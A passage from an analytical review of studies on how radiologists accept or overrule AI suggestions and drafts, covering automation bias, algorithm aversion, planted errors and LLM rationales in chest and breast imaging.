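Sridharan and colleagues interpret the removals as evidence that radiologists appraised the suggestions critically instead of adopting them passively. The removals show that the radiologists did not accept everything, but not that their appraisal was careful, because the software forced a choice on every suggestion and a radiologist can reject one carelessly.

When a radiologist removes a nodule that the form suggested, it counts as one removal whether or not the suggestion was correct. The spot may have been a nipple shadow, so that she corrected an error, or a real nodule, so that she deleted a correct finding. It may also have been a small scar, unchanged for years, that the program had reasonably marked but she saw no need to mention.

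The figures for individual findings have the same weakness. Agreement was lowest for nodules, at 78.2%, with the AI and the final report differing on 230 radiographs. Radiologists added findings to only 33 radiographs in all, so at least 197 of these differences must have been removals. CT could have shown how many of the removed nodules were real, and so whether the removals were evidence against the program or against the radiologists. The researchers did not seek CT or biopsy results because they wanted to reproduce routine practice.

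High agreement is also hard to interpret. Radiologists agreed with the system about pneumothorax on 99.1% of radiographs and disagreed on ten. But the system had classed only 28 radiographs as critical for either pneumothorax or pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen). Radiologists could have rejected a large share of the pneumothorax alerts and still agreed on 99% of the radiographs, because nearly all of them had no pneumothorax.

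The study's reference standard was a single unaided reading by a radiologist. Comparing the removals with the reports from the first session would show whether the radiologists were consistent, but not whether the removals were correct, since a radiologist who overlooked a nodule in December could reject it in February for the same reason.

### Few additions, for better or worse

Radiologists added a finding to 33 radiographs, about one in 32. That would happen if the AI missed something on 3.1% of the radiographs and the radiologists caught every miss, but also if it missed something on 9.3% and they caught a third. In the first case, the AI has excellent sensitivity. In the second, the radiologists may have anchored on the form, taking its list as the starting point and not looking far beyond it.

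An earlier test at the same hospital makes a very low miss rate somewhat doubtful. On 20,944 radiographs, the system's sensitivity for the different levels of urgency ranged from 82% to 93%. Those figures are for the urgency level it assigned, not for each finding, so we can't use them to calculate how many additions to expect. But they suggest that the system overlooked more than a handful of abnormal radiographs.

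The form also covered only ten findings. About 30% of the radiographs came from inpatients and 56% from the emergency department, where catheters, tubes and broken ribs are common. The 33 additions are surprisingly few if they include such things. If they include only the ten target findings, nobody counted how often radiologists typed in the others.

The hospital's existing data could help show whether the AI anchored radiologists. Researchers could list every finding that a radiologist reported unaided in the first session and that the AI did not suggest, then count how many the radiologist reported again in the second. If many were missing, that would suggest anchoring, especially if CT confirmed the findings. Radiologists do not always agree with their own earlier readings, so some findings would be missing anyway, and a fair test would need a control group that read the radiographs twice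 without AI.

### From two minutes to twelve seconds

For the radiographs the system classed as normal, the median time from opening the image to finalising the report fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Across all radiographs, it fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The time saved decreased as the number of findings in a report increased.

Twelve seconds is short, but it does not prove that the radiologists were careless. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest radiographs in daily work, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing abnormal, they averaged 10.8 seconds with its results visible and 13.1 seconds with them hidden. Experienced radiologists can evidently read and report a normal chest radiograph in about 13 seconds without help, so the 2 minutes at Changi looks like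 the unusual figure.

Part of the difference may arise because the hospital's image archive recorded the times in the first session and Augmento recorded them in the second. The median time without AI was a whole number of minutes in every group, which suggests that the archive did not record seconds. If so, a report opened at 10:01 and finalised at 10:03 could have taken anything from just over one minute to just under three. Rounding can't account for the whole difference, because even one minute is far longer than 12 seconds.

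The two sessions differed in other ways too. Every radiologist worked without AI first, so they also had the benefit of practice in the AI session. They are unlikely to have remembered many of the radiographs, since the hospital reports about 145,000 chest radiographs a year. But the first session was part of routine work, with patients waiting for results, whereas every radiograph already had a report by the second. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that reading the same cases twice is artificial.

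The form itself may have saved much of the time. A radiologist who agreed that a radiograph was normal could finalise a ready-made normal report, which an ordinary template can provide without AI. The article's larger result, a 90.6% fall in average turnaround time, is even less informative about drafting, because turnaround time includes the wait since the start of the reporting session and the new system also moved urgent radiographs to the front of the queue.

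To measure the effect of the suggestions, Changi could have radiologists report new patients in Augmento, always with a normal template available, and show them the AI findings for a random half of the radiographs. In the study that varied only whether AI results were shown, showing them saved 1.5 seconds per radiograph overall, but saved no time when the AI had found something abnormal.

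## Correct suggestions that readers overruled

Nobody could tell how many of the findings that radiologists in Singapore struck from the AI's form were real. An experiment at University Hospital Aachen in Germany allows a better check, because six expert radiologists had separately graded the same images. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025; published in *Radiology* in 2026) asked eight readers to report chest radiographs of intensive care patients while a device tracked the readers' eyes.

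The eight readers were four novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training) and four more experienced residents, who had completed their training in radiography and had each reported about 4,500 chest radiographs on average. None was a board-certified radiologist. All eight read the same 35 radiographs in three sessions at least two weeks apart. They typed free text in the first session, filled in a form in the second, and checked a form already filled in by an AI in the third.

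The form had eight items. Readers graded heart size and lung congestion once each, and graded pleural effusion, opacities and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) separately for the left and right sides. For everything except heart size, the grades were none, questionable, mild, moderate and severe. Every item on the empty form was preset to "none" or "normal", so a reader who changed nothing would have reported a normal radiograph.

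### A form that scored higher before anyone edited it

Khoobi and colleagues used weighted kappa to measure agreement with the majority vote of the six experts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their weighting penalised a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade one.

| | Free text | Empty form | AI-prefilled form |
|---|---|---|---|
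| Agreement with the panel, all readers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| More experienced readers | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per radiograph, all readers | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds looking at the image, novices | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Seconds looking at the image, more experienced readers | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The AI alone scored 0.81, higher than any reader in any session. In the third session, every reader could have submitted the AI's form unchanged and received that score. The forms they submitted averaged 0.71. They may well have corrected some of the AI's errors, but by this measure their changes on balance moved the form away from the panel.

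With the AI's help, the readers still closed about half the gap between their score on the empty form and the AI's score. The novices closed more of it than the experienced readers, who had less to gain, and both groups finished at 0.71.

Readers can also overrule a correct suggestion by adding a finding where the AI had put "none". On the empty form, they detected 87% of the findings that the panel considered present but marked only 67% of those it considered absent as absent, so they tended to report too much. With the AI's form, they still made 311 false alarms and missed 89 findings. Khoobi and colleagues don't give the same counts for the AI alone, so we can't tell which errors the readers introduced and which they left in place. But many of the harmful changes may have been additions, unlike the removals in Singapore.

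### Faster reports and little trust

Most of the time saved came from switching from free text to the empty form, which saved 51 seconds per radiograph. The AI's entries saved another 12 seconds overall, but for the more experienced readers they saved about five, which could be due to chance. Free text was also slower than it would be in many hospitals, because readers typed it with keyboard shortcuts instead of dictating.

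The more experienced readers looked at the radiograph for roughly the same time in all three sessions. The novices looked at it for less than a third as long with the AI-prefilled form as with free text. No gaze measure differed significantly between the empty and the prefilled form, but with only four novices the test could easily have missed a real difference. With both forms, readers concentrated on the regions the form asked about and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs.

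These recordings can't show whether a reader looked properly before overruling a particular suggestion, because most of the radiographs had several findings and nobody had marked where each one was.

After the last session, six of the eight readers rated their trust in the AI's predictions as low, which the questionnaire defined as "not at all". One chose neutral and one high. Yet six of the eight found the AI very useful, so at least four gave both answers. Their AI-assisted forms agreed with the panel much better than their unaided ones, which suggests that they kept many of the suggestions they said they didn't trust. Radiologists' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do with its drafts.

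### How much of the gap is aversion

In their results, Khoobi and colleagues attribute the lower score to readers engaging critically with the form. In their discussion, they compare it to algorithm aversion and note that radiologists sometimes override correct suggestions when a system is presented as experimental. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*, which summarises the journal version, repeats the point about aversion.

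The Aachen readers' instructions described the AI as a "work in progress" that agreed with expert radiologists but might make mistakes. A sensible reader would check such a system closely and feel free to change its entries. Because all eight readers received the same warning, the study can't show how much it affected their decisions. The published version lists how the AI is presented, when its output appears and how the interface is designed as questions for future research, according to Radiology Business' *Combining structured reporting with AI drastically reduces turnaround times*.

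Researchers can test the effect of presentation by giving people the same information under different labels. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) did this with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who assessed described cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was randomly labeled as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy. In radiology, researchers could present the same prefilled form as the work of an experimental AI, an approved AI or a colleague. If readers changed the form equally often under all three labels, they would be discounting second opinions in general, and "algorithm aversion" would be a misleading name for their behavior.

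The AI also had an advantage mostly unrelated to skill in reading radiographs. It had learned from more than 120,000 radiographs that the hospital's own radiologists had graded on the same kind of scale, so it learned where, on average, they draw the line between mild and moderate congestion. A majority vote of six experts is also a kind of average. An individual reader who is just as good at seeing congestion may draw the line elsewhere, and the score would count this as disagreement.

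In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), board-certified radiologists assessed 1,100 chest radiographs for six findings. Agreement between two individuals, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.51 for an enlarged heart and 0.23 for edema (fluid in the lung tissue). The study attributed the disagreement on both mainly to "subjective thresholding", meaning that readers set the line between normal and abnormal in different places. Agreement was higher, at 0.66 and 0.30, between two panels of three that each decided by majority vote.

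On the Aachen scale, the panel's majority verdict was "questionable" in only two of 245 gradings, because six people rarely agree on an uncertain grade. The AI always entered its most probable grade, so it would seldom have chosen "questionable" either. A careful reader who changed "none" to "questionable" would usually have gone from agreeing with the panel to disagreeing with it, even though a referring doctor might have found the doubt useful.

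The fixed order of the sessions is a weaker objection. By the third session the readers had seen every radiograph twice and had practised with the form, which may explain some of the rise from 0.60 to 0.71. But practice should have brought them closer to the panel, so it can't easily explain why they finished below the AI.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That also explains the Aachen results poorly, because the readers there received no feedback and could only have found mistakes by comparing the AI's entries with their own judgement. The readers probably did show algorithm aversion in the broader sense of giving advice too little weight. But some of the 0.10 difference reflects the hospital's grading habits, and the study doesn't show that readers removed findings that would have changed anyone's treatment.

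### Two hundred radiologists and a probability

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and earlier experiment, which measured how much weight 227 professional radiologists gave an AI. The researchers recruited most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The results first appeared as a working paper in July 2023. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019. A newer model would probably be more accurate, and radiologists might use it differently.

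The radiologists assessed chest radiographs from 324 patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the image alone or with the AI's probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, or both. They used a slider to give their own probability that each finding was present, then decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who had access to the clinical history, provided the reference assessments.

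The experiment had three designs, because each way of comparing readings with and without AI has a weakness:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition, so they never saw a case twice.
- In the second, 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a case.
- In the third, 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

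The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, and ideally combining its probabilities with the radiologists' would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probability moved their estimates 18% closer to it, but no closer to the reference on average. Clinical history reduced their average distance from the reference by 4%. The AI's probability made estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent.

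Initial distrust of the AI is a weaker explanation here than in Aachen. These radiologists had studied the AI's performance figures and fifty examples of its output before they started. At the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

### How a sound suggestion gets struck

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes in combining evidence, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose one in ten patients has a pleural effusion, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as likely if there is an effusion, which raises her odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The AI then suggests an effusion, which it does six times as often when one is present as when one isn't. Multiplying her odds by six gives 18 to 9, or 67%. If she reports any finding she considers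 more likely than not, she keeps the effusion in the report.

Now suppose she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. She then multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, about 2.45, instead of by 6. This raises her estimate from 25% to about 45% (odds of 0.82 to 1), and she may still delete the effusion from the report. The edit log would then record only that she rejected the suggestion, not that it had raised her estimate.

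This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has an effusion, also knowing what the radiologist saw doesn't help us predict what the AI will suggest. That is unlikely when both look at the same image, because a skin fold that resembles an effusion can mislead both.

Suppose the AI suggests an effusion in 60% of all patients who have one and 10% of those who don't, which gives the factor of 6. Among patients with a shadow like this one, it might suggest an effusion in 60% of those who have one but 30% of those who don't. A radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account should then multiply the odds of an effusion by only 2, which gives a probability of 40%.

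| How the evidence is combined | Probability of an effusion |
|---|---|
| The radiologist's reading alone | 25% |
| AI at full weight, evidence independent | 67% |
| AI at half weight, evidence treated as independent | 45% |
| AI at full weight, allowing for the shared shadow | 40% |

If the radiologist and the AI are both relying on the same shadow, a radiologist who gives the AI half weight puts the chance of an effusion at 45%, which is slightly too high. She has discounted the AI but also counted the shadow twice, and the two mistakes nearly cancel. Deleting the effusion from the report is then reasonable, though it was a mistake when the evidence was independent. To judge whether she gave the AI too little weight, we would need to know how much its suggestion added to what she had already seen.

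Agarwal and colleagues estimated both mistakes with this formula:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(weight of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor in the example, 6 or 2. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1 and would use the factor of 2, which allows for the shared image. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. With these weights and a factor of 6, the probability in the example is about 38%. Two other models allowed for the shared image but fitted the data worse, with b at 0.25 and 0.53 and d close to 1. All three models imply that radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading, though they differ on how much less.

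These estimates come from the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs and describe the typical radiologist. The weights varied considerably between individuals, and 48% of all the radiologists did better with AI on the two main findings.

Underweighting alone would not have made radiologists less accurate on average, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction still brings it closer to the truth. Double counting can lead a radiologist to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives an effusion a 30% probability, which seems worrying compared with the usual 10%. If the AI normally gives about 60% when a shadow like this comes from a real effusion, then 30% is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal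 combination of the evidence would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists willing to add a finding but not to dismiss one. The data don't support this, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI read a case alone than to show the radiologist the AI's prediction. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one model that gave probabilities without explanations. The results apply even less directly to drafts. "Small left pleural effusion" reads the same whether the AI gave the finding a probability of 55% or 99%, so a radiologist can't give an uncertain suggestion less weight than a confident one unless the draft states the uncertainty.

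### Who benefits from the AI

A hospital might hope to show AI suggestions only to the radiologists who use them well. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists. They analysed 140 radiologists from the first two designs of the same experiment, on 15 tasks such as detecting a rib fracture or an enlarged heart. They calculated how much closer each radiologist's estimates were to the experts' probability with AI than without it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

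Across all tasks, the effect of AI assistance ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. That range is modest but not trivial, since the radiologists' average error without AI was about 6 to 14 points. On the broad question of whether a radiograph was abnormal, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict, separately or together, which radiologists would benefit from AI. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it either, which contradicts the common assumption that AI helps the weakest radiologists most.

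Yu and colleagues show how easily a study could mistakenly find that radiologists who make larger errors gain more from AI. A radiologist who has a bad day without AI will probably do better next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same bad readings to classify her as weak and to measure her improvement, they credit the AI with improvement that would have happened anyway. When the team calculated gains this way, they found a strong link between large errors and large gains. When they used one set of patients to measure skill and another to measure the gain, the link was no longer significant.

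The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the AI was within 20 points of the experts' probability, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 16.8 points, but this group had only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the first. So radiologists who gave the AI too little weight overall could still move far toward its prediction when it was badly wrong. Asking them to trust the AI more would have increased the weight they gave to both its good and bad predictions.

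Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same data and included all 227 radiologists. The study had no new participants, so it is not a replication. Martin added a second characteristic, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration, or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. A difference of one standard deviation changed the expected gain by 0.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.5 points for calibration. The average gain was 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6% correct. The calibration result makes sense if using advice well requires knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable.

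Selecting radiologists on this basis would be premature. The link was no longer statistically significant when calibration was assessed with another standard measure. It was also not significant, for either accuracy or calibration, in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to approximate the group that Yu and colleagues studied.

### Two years of rejections in live use

These readers all used the AI for a few sessions at most, and radiologists who work with one for years may treat it differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an approved AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. The data cover more than 100,000 scans.

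At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. When the AI reported no embolism, they agreed 97% of the time. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged embolisms, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Rejections fell by more than half as the radiologists saw more of the AI's errors, whereas they should have risen if seeing an algorithm make mistakes drove radiologists away from it. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or the AI may have improved. They may also have checked it less, especially since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but a few wrongly accepted or rejected clots would hardly affect mortality across a hospital system.

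The fall in rejections also doesn't show how many of the early ones were mistakes. An independent panel could reread a sample of scans whose flags radiologists rejected in the first months, mixed with scans whose flags they accepted in the second year, without knowing which were which. If most of the scans with rejected flags showed a clot, the radiologists had been overruling correct suggestions. They had since started to accept wrong ones if many of the scans with accepted flags showed no clot.

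## Wrong suggestions that readers accepted

To find out how often radiologists accept an AI's wrong suggestions, researchers can plant the errors themselves.

### Twelve wrong categories in forty mammograms

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the system and chosen its suggestions.

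Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Categories 1 and 2 mean a normal or benign result, 3 means a probably benign finding, and 4 and 5 mean a finding suspicious enough for doctors to consider a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
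|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The average inexperienced reader chose the right category for only two or three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, compared with five or six for the average very experienced reader. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

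These gaps overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because nobody read any of the mammograms without a suggestion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian residents working without AI matched two experts' verdict on the exact category only 46.6% of the time. If Dratsch's inexperienced readers would also have been right about half the time on their own, about 30 points of their 60-point gap came from correct suggestions raising their accuracy, and about 30 from wrong ones lowering it.

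A study in Milan counted how often radiologists changed their decisions after seeing deliberately wrong advice. The radiologists followed the advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The system's 30% error rate was also very high. A more accurate system would mislead readers less often, but they might be less prepared for each mistake, especially if it came after hundreds of correct suggestions instead of ten.

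Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. In Dratsch's study, inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed when the suggested category was too high.

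### A second look or just reassurance

Cîrlig and colleagues asked residents why they changed their assessments, but planted no errors. Ten residents with three to 12 months' experience of breast imaging each assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again with their first answers and the output of a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and only their confidence in it in another 325 (14.6%). For each change, they picked one of three reasons.

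| Reason | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trust in the AI over the first judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

The residents attributed a little over a third of their category changes to a second look at something they had missed. They hardly ever gave this reason when only their confidence changed. The second reason on the list fits these confidence changes badly, since the first judgement stayed the same, but residents who merely felt reassured had no better option.

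Across all readings, residents' confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times, while their exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Residents would have gained some confidence from seeing the images twice, and the study had no second reading without AI to measure how much. But reassurance matters even when the category stays the same, because a resident who was rightly unsure about a mass may drop a cautious phrase from the report or decide not to ask a senior colleague, and later readers won't know she had doubts.

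Of the 216 changed categories, 131 moved closer to the experts' verdict and 80 moved further away. When the program had marked nothing, residents changed 79 categories, 67 of them to a less suspicious one. They treated a missing mark as evidence that the breast was normal, which is reasonable up to a point. But the program analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional mammogram. The residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers, and a missing mark was no evidence about anything visible only there.

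### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a device tracked their eyes. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial program made by Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked.

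Without AI, the median reader found 71% (ten) of the 14 cancers that the AI missed. With AI, the figure fell to 39% (five to six), so the missing marks apparently misled these experienced readers. The false marks did not mislead them overall, since specificity on the wrongly marked normal mammograms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

Both results could also be explained by readers becoming generally more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The order of the rounds could have contributed, because everyone read without AI first. Detection of the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly is a way to check this, because general reluctance should have lowered it too.

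The displayed scores may also have helped readers dismiss the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three false marks, which the program had scored at 10% to 35% for suspicion of cancer. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it, so a mark with a low score may reassure readers more than no mark.

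When readers examined mammograms with cancers that the program had missed, their eyes paused less often with the AI than without it (0.44 compared with 0.47 times a second). Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), interpret this as reduced search. But readers spent roughly half a minute on each mammogram, so the difference is about one pause, which seems too small to explain why each reader missed four or five more cancers with the AI. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. That would be automation bias with little complacency, and telling readers to search longer would not prevent it.

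### Errors planted in draft reports

Taib's readers saw marks on images rather than sentences in a draft report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, December 2024) describes a pilot experiment with wrong text. One board-certified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, starting half from a draft and half from a template describing a normal scan.

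GPT-4 made the drafts by adding findings from the original reports to the normal template. In half the cases it also introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding. The readers had to check the text against the images and correct any errors.

The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. Much of this came from one reader, whose median fell from 678 to 356 seconds. The other two readers' medians fell by 42 and 25 seconds, though one of them took longer on average with drafts. An independent radiologist found 0.38 clinically significant errors per finished report with the template and 0.27 with the draft, but the difference was not statistically significant.

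Acosta and colleagues call it promising that accuracy stayed stable despite the planted errors, but they ask for larger studies before drawing conclusions about vigilance. Their caution is right, because the averages come from only about 11 errors in 29 reports with the template and eight in 30 with drafts. Even if every error were independent, the true error rate with drafts could plausibly be from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with the template, so the study could easily have missed a considerable harmful effect.

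A second problem, which more reports would not fix, is that the template gave readers far more to correct. A normal template for a patient with five abnormalities leaves out all five. If readers fail to add one in ten, the finished report has 0.5 errors on average. Suppose the AI draft includes four of the five, and readers overlook the missing one 40% of the time. The finished report then has 0.4 errors on average, so reports can improve even when readers are four times as likely to miss each omission.

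The researchers don't report how many planted errors remained in the signed reports, which is the figure needed to measure vigilance. GPT-4 planted perhaps 30 errors across about 15 of the 30 drafts. If all eight significant errors in the finished reports came from the drafts, the readers failed to correct at least a quarter of the planted errors, but if none did, they caught every significant one.

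The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether real or invented. This drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones, which had no text to highlight. Separate results for these two types of error would have been more useful than the total.

Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of the four, Pranav Rajpurkar, co-founded. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a much larger evaluation, of over 20,000 images. In it, radiologists made fewer major errors with Aidoc's drafting platform, but the lower total does not show how many wrong drafts they signed.

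### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A language model can also give reasons for its suggestion. In August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published an experiment on how such reasons affect readers, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET, choosing from a list of diagnoses. They worked first without help and then with one of two models, assigned at random, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. The cases came from a Korean teaching collection, so they were probably harder than those in a normal day's work.

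GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and gave the right diagnosis in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. Both models briefly explained why each diagnosis fitted, and the researchers scored these rationales for quality.

One woman had a mass in her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported this with a CT description of the mass that scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers who saw it accepted the suggestion.

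Better rationales lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion, multiplying them by 0.79, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one, multiplying them by 1.71. For example, if readers with a weaker rationale made each mistake 30% of the time, readers with a better one would reject about 25% of correct suggestions and accept about 42% of wrong ones.

| Mistake | Weaker rationale | Better rationale |
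|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct suggestion | 30% | 25% |
| Accepting a wrong suggestion | 30% | 42% |

With a model that is right in 76 of 100 cases, the better rationales would lead readers to accept about four more correct suggestions and three more wrong ones. With a model that is right in 27 of 100, readers would accept one more correct suggestion and nine more wrong ones. On these assumptions, good explanations are worth having only if the model is already fairly accurate.

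Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). In the example, greater expertise would lower acceptance from 42% to 28% when the rationale is good, which is nearly the rate for a less expert reader given a weaker rationale. Expertise would therefore roughly cancel the effect of the better rationale, but the more expert readers would still accept more than a quarter of wrong suggestions. Readers who were confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80).

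The researchers assigned the models at random, but not the quality of each rationale, so that quality may not have caused all of this. A model can produce a more convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one, and readers are more likely to accept such a diagnosis whatever the rationale. Sarcoma, for example, is a plausible mistake for a mass in the chest wall.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised the format of the model's explanation. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and a CT or MRI image. Step-by-step explanations led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists rely on the model more appropriately, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses,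 a format more familiar to doctors, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. They may find it easier to spot a faulty step in an argument than a faulty entry in a list. An ordinary draft report states the findings without either kind of explanation, so the radiologist has no reasoning to check.

### How a draft could weaken checking

Fluent text could make a wrong draft look more reliable than it is. A tired or unsure resident may leave hesitant phrases or unfinished sentences in a report, which can alert the attending. A language model can describe a nonexistent effusion as smoothly as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this risk plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Song's experiment comes close, but it used rationales, which are meant to persuade the reader, unlike drafts. A direct test would give radiologists the same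 errors in polished and in clumsy prose.

Checking a draft for omissions is slow because the radiologist has to search the whole image. If she needs 20 seconds to search both lungs for nodules and one draft in 50 omits one, she spends nearly 17 minutes searching for every omission she could catch, and most of that time seems wasted. The draft may also falsely say something like "The lungs are clear", which could reassure her more than the absence of a mark on a mammogram would.

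Overlooked omissions also distort radiologists' sense of how accurate a system is. Suppose the AI omits a finding in five of every 100 drafts and the radiologist catches three. Unless someone tells her about the other two, she will think that 97 drafts were right. If she then checks less and catches only one in the next 100, she will think that 99 were right and trust the system more, although it has not improved. This may be one reason why the readers in Hong's experiment approved more drafts as they went on.

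Taib and colleagues tested how experienced screening readers responded to omissions, but they used marks on images rather than draft reports. Acosta and colleagues put omissions into draft reports but did not state how many remained in the final reports.

Editing the wording could also draw attention away from the images, since complacency tends to appear when tasks compete for attention. A radiologist who has shortened three sentences and removed "is seen" twice may feel that she has reviewed the report thoroughly, although none of those edits required her to look at the scan. Acosta's software recorded only when a reader opened and signed each report, so the times do not show how much of the interval went to wording. Khoobi and colleagues tracked readers' eyes in Aachen, but their readers checked a form and had no prose to edit.

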